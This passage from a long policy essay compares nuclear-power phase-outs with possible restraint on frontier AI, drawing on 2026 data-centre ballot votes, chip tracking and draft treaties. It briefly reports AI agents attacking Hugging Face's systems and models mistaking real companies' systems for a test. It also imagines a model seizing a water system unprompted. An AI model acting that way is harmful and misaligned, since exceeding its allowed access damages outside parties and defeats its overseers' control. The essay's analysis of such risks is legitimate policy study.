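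Another objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can persuade others to adopt safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

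### The votes on data centres

The strongest public resistance to AI in 2026 was to data centres. On 3 November American voters decided local measures on them, and almost all the results went against the industry. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), using the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot, counted 41 measures in ten states. Voters had chosen to keep data centres out in at least 33 places. The industry's only clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review process for industrial projects.

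Other counts differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* used the same tracker but counted 45 measures, including five without results. It also cited a second tracker that listed 46 measures. Of these, 33 would limit data centres, and all 33 were set to pass. The other 13 would permit data centres, and 11 of them were set to fail. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counted thirteen states instead of ten.

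The measures ranged from permanent bans to temporary moratoriums and limits on size. In Ohio, where most of the votes took place, several passed with more than 70 percent support. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

Voters objected mainly to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, pollution and noise. Mother Jones quotes an organiser in northern Florida who said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. In Texas, candidates campaigned against tax breaks for data centres. These are objections to a large industrial site, and people would have had most of them even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

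Polls do not show how much the disclosures mattered. An August survey published by the news site Heatmap found that 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. It followed the July disclosures, but the question was about buildings, not dangerous software. In a poll taken just after the election, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Because that question combined the two subjects, someone worried about a water bill could have given the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. Neither poll compares opinion before and after July.

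### Fewer data centres, or data centres elsewhere

Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans were in force across the country by November but had delayed only three projects. Those projects had a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expected to bring into service by 2027. The article gives no source for these figures, and they leave out any project that a company moved or never proposed because it expected a refusal.

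The figures also cannot show whether developers built elsewhere instead. A town can refuse a particular site, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham, but a data centre developer can often find another. Many of the bans may also cover places where nobody planned to build. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for much smaller sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their largest projects faced delays. About 40 such sites would provide one gigawatt.

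Statewide pauses would be harder to avoid. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for one, and the governor-elect of Texas urged the current governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature met. Georgia and Texas matter most to the industry because companies are building many data centres there. None of the three had taken office at the start of December.

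## Which of the conditions a frontier AI disclosure would share

AI differs from nuclear power in several ways that matter for restraint. For example, if a town turns away a data centre, the company can still train its model somewhere else. Of the seven conditions that might explain lasting restraint, a disclosure by an American developer would fully meet only one, open politics. It would partly meet three others, because some people can refuse a site, older models can do much of the work of newer ones, and opponents have begun to organise. It would not meet the remaining three, because the industry is growing, a halt would be easy to reverse, and a country that stopped alone could lose a great deal.

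### How a disclosure differs from an accident

A reactor accident leaves evidence that outsiders can check. Instruments in Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout regardless of what Soviet officials said. The evidence for an AI disclosure may consist of records on the developer's computers about a model that nobody outside the company can run. In that case, the developer largely decides what the public learns and when.

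The public may therefore see only a small part of the problem, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the national security think tank CNAS. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". It also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who points out that companies face more pressure to report an incident that harms outsiders than one they can contain. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public first. No US government body oversees models that companies use only internally, and in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the public ones.

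Governments have hidden nuclear accidents too, as Soviet authorities did in 1957. But a nuclear regulator can send inspectors into a plant, while METR, as a private nonprofit, needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the attack.

People can also agree on what a model did and still disagree about what it means. Anthropic's models apparently mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise. One reader may conclude that the test was badly designed, and another that such models should not have internet access. A third may suspect the company of advertising how powerful its product is, a motive nobody attributed to the owners of Three Mile Island.

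Finally, a disclosure may have no victims. Three Mile Island had none either, and people still reacted strongly, but the accident disrupted people's lives. Families near the plant left home without knowing when they could return. A company's report about a failed test doesn't require its readers to do anything.

### Refusing a site

Data centres need land, electricity and often a lot of water, so local governments can obstruct them much as they did reactors. On 23 November 2026 the city council of Aurora, Colorado, paused applications for new data centres across much of the city until September 2027 at the latest. The same evening the mayor announced that a developer had dropped a 500-megawatt project there, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*. But the council left land further east open to data centres, and Microsoft had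 applied to build one hours before the pause took effect.

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now act before a developer has proposed anything. A refusal costs least at that stage, as it did with reactors. However, the refusals may not last. A permanent ban on data centres would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), although the law varies by state and judges have decided few cases. Most local governments therefore choose temporary pauses, which, unlike California's ban on new reactors, lapse unless officials renew them. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 six days after the midterm elections.

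A state can close off far more sites than a city can. New York has launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In August, governors and legislators in other states were hesitant to follow, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Even a lasting local ban would do little about the danger an AI disclosure revealed. When New York closed the Shoreham nuclear plant, Long Islanders no longer had to fear an accident there. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the water use, but it cannot refuse a training run, and a model trained in another state can attack the town's computers just as easily.

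National governments could do more, because they could control the chips. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, that a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government that tracked those chips could refuse to allow a training run, much as the NRC can refuse a licence. This system is still only a proposal. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people.

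### Older models as substitutes

Most people who use AI at work could manage with last year's model. A halt to new models would take away nothing they already have, just as giving up Zwentendorf, the Austrian plant that never ran, took away no electricity people were already using. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, makes use of this by letting people keep existing models while banning any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

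But an older model is a poor substitute for the most capable one when the user has to compete with someone who has it. A bank that protects its systems with last year's model is less safe if criminals have this year's. Armies, intelligence agencies and AI developers have the same problem. Electricity is different, because a kilowatt-hour from coal heats a house as well as one from uranium, whatever the neighbours use.

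Users could more easily give up one company's model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could turn to Anthropic or Google. Having these alternatives makes it easier to stop a particular release, but customers who switch are still using frontier AI.

Substitution will probably become harder. Barnett expects businesses, armies and individuals to depend increasingly on AI, which would make it politically harder to restrict. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already rely on would be more like closing Sweden's twelve reactors than leaving Zwentendorf idle.

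### Rising demand

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Leading American companies, by contrast, will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to a projection cited by CNAS, which warns that they are racing to release models that justify the expense. AI developers therefore have much more reason to resist a halt than utilities had in 1979.

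Demand can also collapse quickly, as it did for reactors in the mid-1970s. If AI earns much less than investors expect, a later disclosure could come when companies are already cancelling projects. A halt would then be more likely, but much of the cause would be financial rather than public fear.

The money spent on data centres is also less of an obstacle to halting training than it seems. An idle reactor earns nothing, but a data centre built to train new models can still run existing ones for paying customers. A halt would hurt companies that had promised investors rapid progress, but it would not make their data centres worthless.

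### Opponents and open politics

Resistance to data centres is well organised and crosses party lines. Humans First, a conservative group, toured the country in 2026 to campaign against them, and many on the left also want more local control, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Opponents in California talked mainly about electricity, water, air pollution and jobs. A company can meet most of those objections by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, and still train the same models.

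The people who fear the models have experts and a draft treaty, but no mass movement or political party like the German Greens. They could still join with voters who dislike data centres, as academics and farmers joined at Wyhl. Those voters might well support a law on dangerous models if a politician offered them one. By the end of November, though, the local votes had restricted only data centre buildings.

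The United States has open politics, and journalists, employees and outside testers all revealed parts of the 2026 incidents. But this openness helps opponents of AI less than it helped opponents of reactors. Utilities needed a licence, which citizens could contest at a hearing, whereas AI developers can start a training run without one. In China, the other main centre of frontier development, opponents have far fewer ways to exert influence.

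### A halt that is easy to reverse

Unlike the owner of a dismantled reactor, an AI developer that pauses keeps everything it needs to restart, including its chips, staff and models. OpenAI's September pause ended in less than two weeks.

The closest equivalent to demolishing a reactor would be deleting a model, but Barnett explains why nobody could rely on deletion. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training leaves many copies on many chips. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove this to a foreign government. Although training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a few are enough to run it.

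Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. Any legal limit on computing power would therefore get weaker each year unless governments lowered it or restricted research as well. Most countries that gave up nuclear power still allowed research on it, which did little to weaken their bans because no discovery let small groups build reactors. AI research might eventually let small groups train dangerous models without a large data centre.

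Control over chips could help a halt last. Barnett notes that new ways of making advanced chips have historically taken decades to mature. If governments kept chipmaking in a few places and limited what the factories sold, a company trying to evade a halt could not easily make its own chips.

### Stopping while rivals continue

Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is the lower end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. They think that even if both countries paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years unless the two could enforce the pause worldwide. Unlike the countries that gave up reactors, an American government that stopped AI development alone would risk a rival gaining decisive power over it.

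The companies face a similar problem with each other. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest developers "hostages of one another", because if one takes risks, the others may feel they have to follow. He suggests that they regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did. That may be harder for them than for American utilities, most of which sold electricity in separate territories and so gained little from an accident at someone else's reactor. An AI company can win customers when a rival has to withdraw a model.

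A short pause need not hurt a leading company much financially. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay. The fear of falling behind is also a weaker reason to race if nobody can control the systems in question, because the country that builds them first will not gain the power it hoped for. A government that believed this would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built, so it would want an agreement with them rather than a pause of its own.

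### Why national restraint protects less against AI

The worst effects of a reactor accident fall mostly on the surrounding region. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but the evacuated towns and most of the known thyroid cancers were in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. A country that closes its reactors therefore removes most of its own risk, even if its neighbours keep their reactors running. The worst AI accidents would not be confined to one region. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face over the internet, and they could have reached a company on another continent the same way.

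Suppose five countries of equal size each run the same number of reactors, and 80 percent of the harm from any accident falls on the country where it happens and 5 percent on each of the others. A country that closes its own reactors avoids 80 percent of its expected harm. Now suppose that each country has one AI developer instead, and that an accident with any of their models would harm all five countries equally. A country that shuts down its own developer avoids only 20 percent of its expected harm, and even less if the other developers hire its staff and speed up.

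The United States has far more than a fifth of frontier development, so it could reduce the danger more than any other country, at least until others caught up. If Germany or Britain gave up frontier AI, its citizens would be almost as exposed to the danger as before. National rules, such as a ban on using unreliable models in a country's hospitals, still help where the harm is local.

### The same danger with and without victims

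Suppose a developer's newest model can take over the control systems of a city's water supply and tends to do so without being told. In the first case, the developer discovers this in a simulation, publishes a warning and delays the release. In the second, the developer's tests miss the problem. An engineering firm uses the model on a real water system, contaminated water reaches thousands of homes, and 30 people die. Investigators use the water company's records to trace the commands to the model.

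| Condition | Published warning | Accident with 30 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can refuse | Towns can refuse buildings, but only the developer holds back the model | Courts or regulators may order the developer to withdraw it |
| Bearable substitutes | Older models, for most uses | The same |
| Already losing orders or money | No | Perhaps for risky uses, if insurers and customers pull out |
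| Organised opposition beforehand | Partly | Partly, but bereaved families may join afterwards |
| Open politics | Yes, but the developer holds most of the evidence | Yes, and investigators can demand the evidence |
| Lock-in | No | Only if legislators pass a lasting law while people are alarmed |
| Little loss from stopping alone | No | No, unless rivals are alarmed too |

An accident that killed people would make a halt much more likely, because families could sue, a court could demand the developer's records, and a politician proposing a ban could point to the victims. But the halt would not be much more likely to last, because older models would be no better than before, the weights would be just as easy to copy, and Chinese developers would keep working.

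Being able to trace the deaths to the model matters almost as much as the deaths themselves. Everyone knew whose reactor had failed at Three Mile Island. In the second version of the story, the developer could blame the engineering firm for giving the model too much access, and the firm could blame the water company. Without clear records, they might argue for years while the public lost interest.

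Legislators might also react narrowly by banning AI from water systems. That would be a reasonable response to the deaths, but the developer could continue training more capable models. An accident would do more to restrain AI development if it frightened several governments at once, as Chernobyl did. The United States and China might then be willing to stop together, which would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone.

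### Lessons that other writers draw

In the AI Impacts case study, Jeffrey Heninger concludes that technological development is not inevitable, because political decisions can determine whether people use a technology. He also thinks the public and politicians can react decisively to a warning, though not always wisely. The German and Austrian cases support his conclusions. The United States is a weaker example than he suggests, because slow demand and expensive loans also stopped utilities from ordering reactors, and looser rules would not have changed either. He estimates that each year American regulations cost the country tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. But the financial estimate assumes that different rules would let reactors replace a fifth of American electricity at $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal.

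Some people who want stricter rules for AI conclude from Three Mile Island that campaigners should find allies and write workable proposals before an accident, because legislators who act in a hurry may pass laws that do little. The German movement's success supports this advice, but the French movement's failure suggests that preparation is not enough without some way to influence the government. Allies can also drive away other supporters, since a campaign that looks left-wing may lose conservatives. The opposition to data centres has avoided this so far.

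Others fear restraint and want to prevent the accident that might cause it. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that a single disaster could turn the public against AI and stall innovation. The full version, in Just Security, adds that China might then overtake the United States. The commentary cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. That figure is weak evidence of what one accident can do, because American orders had collapsed before the accident and Csereklyei's pooled results showed no measurable effect. Still, people who want to slow AI down could also support the commentary's modest proposals for a government body with real expertise and a central system for reporting incidents.

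*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas thinks we underestimate how often restraint happens, because people forget technologies that were never built. This is a fair point, but some of his cases may not be restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, though the batteries of the time were also poor, and abandoning a technology because it works badly is not restraint.

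Maas doubts that AI resembles his successful cases. Many of those technologies promised no profit until they were finished, belonged to a single institution, or were already unpopular. AI earns money at every stage and several companies build it, though it has become more unpopular since he wrote, at least where data centres are concerned.

Most research on the nuclear analogy does not focus on phase-outs or public backlash. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, that it changes quickly and that private companies dominate it. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She also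 describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A frightening AI accident might create a similar opportunity, and the United States could waste it by again proposing a plan that seems designed to preserve its lead.

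Barnett mainly advises governments to act before such an accident. He wants them to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor their use, so that they could stop dangerous training later if they decided to. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little now, and that nobody will be able to recognise the point at which it becomes too late. A sceptic could answer that close monitoring of chips gives governments a good deal of power over a technology whose worst dangers remain uncertain. Barnett also concedes that his plan is less useful to governments that would accept lower assurance, and therefore less safety. But waiting is riskier with AI than it was with reactors. Germany could let its plants run for decades after Chernobyl and still close every one of them, whereas a government may be unable to shut down a dangerous model once it has spread to thousands of private computers.
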